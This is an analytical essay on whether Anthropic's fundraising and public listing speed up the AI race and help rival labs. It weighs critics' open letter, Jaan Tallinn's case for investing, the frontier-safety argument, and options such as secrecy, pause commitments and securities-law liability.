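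These are mostly reasons to doubt that Anthropic still deserves its label. They bear on rivals' funding only if people joined or funded Anthropic because they expected it not to race, in which case the label helped create a competitor they wouldn't knowingly have supported. Samin thinks the label did attract a great deal of talent and money, though he considers other frontier labs worse.

The open letter's signatories add that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and "races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, in announcing the letter, also accused Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The charge about investors is well founded, since Anthropic's S-1 contains both the warning about self-improving AI and the plan to build it.

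However, the letter contains no claim that Anthropic's fundraising helps its rivals. Its signatories share a distrust of Anthropic's power, but they would disagree about whether helping them was bad, since they include the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and the head of a group that wants development paused.

### The case for investing, and for staying at the frontier

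Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round, describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He gives three reasons. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found venture capital without him. Being richer lets him give more away. And his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do well.

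The last two reasons hold up fairly well if he can sell the shares in time. He has called the difficulty of selling them a serious constraint on his giving. Anthropic's listing should ease that constraint once early investors are free to sell.

His claim about founders is harder to check for 2021. SSI and Thinking Machines Lab raised billions before they had products, but that was after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's first big round led by a venture firm also came after ChatGPT, in May 2023. Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised venture money from the start but didn't want investors' profit motive to shape their plans. He was well placed to know, though he also has an interest in believing it.

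Tallinn accepts that critics have a fair point if one judges the policy that all investors like him follow, not just his own decision. Suppose 20 investors are each ready to put $10 million into a $100 million round. If one drops out, the lab still raises the full amount. If 12 drop out because they share the same worry, it falls $20 million short, even though each of them could truthfully have said that the round would go ahead without them.

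Tallinn also admits he worried that investing would signal approval. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, gave this as one of his main reasons for declining a chance to invest. Venture firms probably learned little about AI's profits from Tallinn's investment, but it may have reassured researchers deciding where to work.

Anthropic's broader case for its own existence is that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The company calls this strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. It has also argued that the most serious problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models.

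Organisations can sometimes get access to frontier models without building them, as government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute do. But these testers depend on the labs' cooperation and can't decide how a lab trains its next model.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it influences other labs. After it released the first safety policy of its kind in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, and when Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman backed the call within days. An outside campaigner would have struggled to get these responses.

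But this influence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. "Coming regardless" implies that rivals would do much the same without Anthropic, which puts the replacement percentage close to 100%. Yet a lab important enough to change its rivals' safety policies is probably important enough to change their budgets too. Anthropic can't easily claim a large influence on safety and almost none on the race, though it can reasonably believe that its good influence outweighs the harm.

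### What a lab could change

US law requires a company going public to describe the facts and risks that matter to investors, but not to estimate its total market. Anthropic could have left out its $40 trillion market estimate, which rivals can repeat to their own investors. If the omission had lowered its offer price by 5%, Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less from the $81.3 billion offering.

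Winner-take-all claims are harder to leave out of an S-1 than out of a private pitch. If Anthropic's managers believe that the first lab to automate its own research will beat the rest, buyers of the company's shares need to know that another lab could get there first. Anthropic might mislead them if it left that belief out of the filing, though it could still describe self-improvement only as a risk and not as an advantage. Fraud law also covers what labs tell investors privately, but no rule would have required Anthropic to predict in 2023 that latecomers could never catch up.

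A private lab can keep its valuation secret, although most private share sales in the United States require a short public notice of the amount raised. Secrecy would remove the headline price that rivals use in negotiations, but it would also make hiring harder because recruits want to know what their shares are worth. Secrets also get out, as Anthropic's pitch deck and draft prospectus did. A listed company can keep even less secret because it can't give important news to favoured investors first.

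Secrecy also leaves outsiders with less information to check, including about safety. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had no legal duty to tell investors publicly that its models were becoming harder to measure.

When Anthropic filed its S-1, it had spent little of the money it had raised, so it could probably have raised smaller rounds for a while. But it had promised to pay its computing suppliers far more than it had in cash, and suppliers may demand better terms from a customer with less cash.

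Rivals might also gain if Anthropic raised less. If it had raised half as much in May 2026 and 30% of the other $32.5 billion had gone to rivals, they would have received $9.75 billion. That could be more than they would have lost because a smaller round is a weaker signal to investors.

A lab could state publicly which test results would make it stop training and how long it would wait. Anthropic came close to linking such a promise to its fundraising in its 2023 policy, where it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. Samin says later versions dropped this commitment without any announcement.

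If the lab set clear conditions for stopping, investors would know that growth might stop, and September's sell-off suggests they would react. If the lab stopped alone, though, its rivals could win its customers and the investors who lost patience. It would risk less by promising to stop only if other leading labs did too, but then any one of them could prevent the stop by continuing.

Securities law could strengthen such a promise. Shareholders can sue a listed company over a specific statement that misleads them, so a lab would risk a lawsuit by publishing conditions it didn't mean to follow. That risk also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, because US courts often treat general assurances as mere promotion. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He named no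 test or threshold, so a shareholder would struggle to prove that the company had broken the promise.
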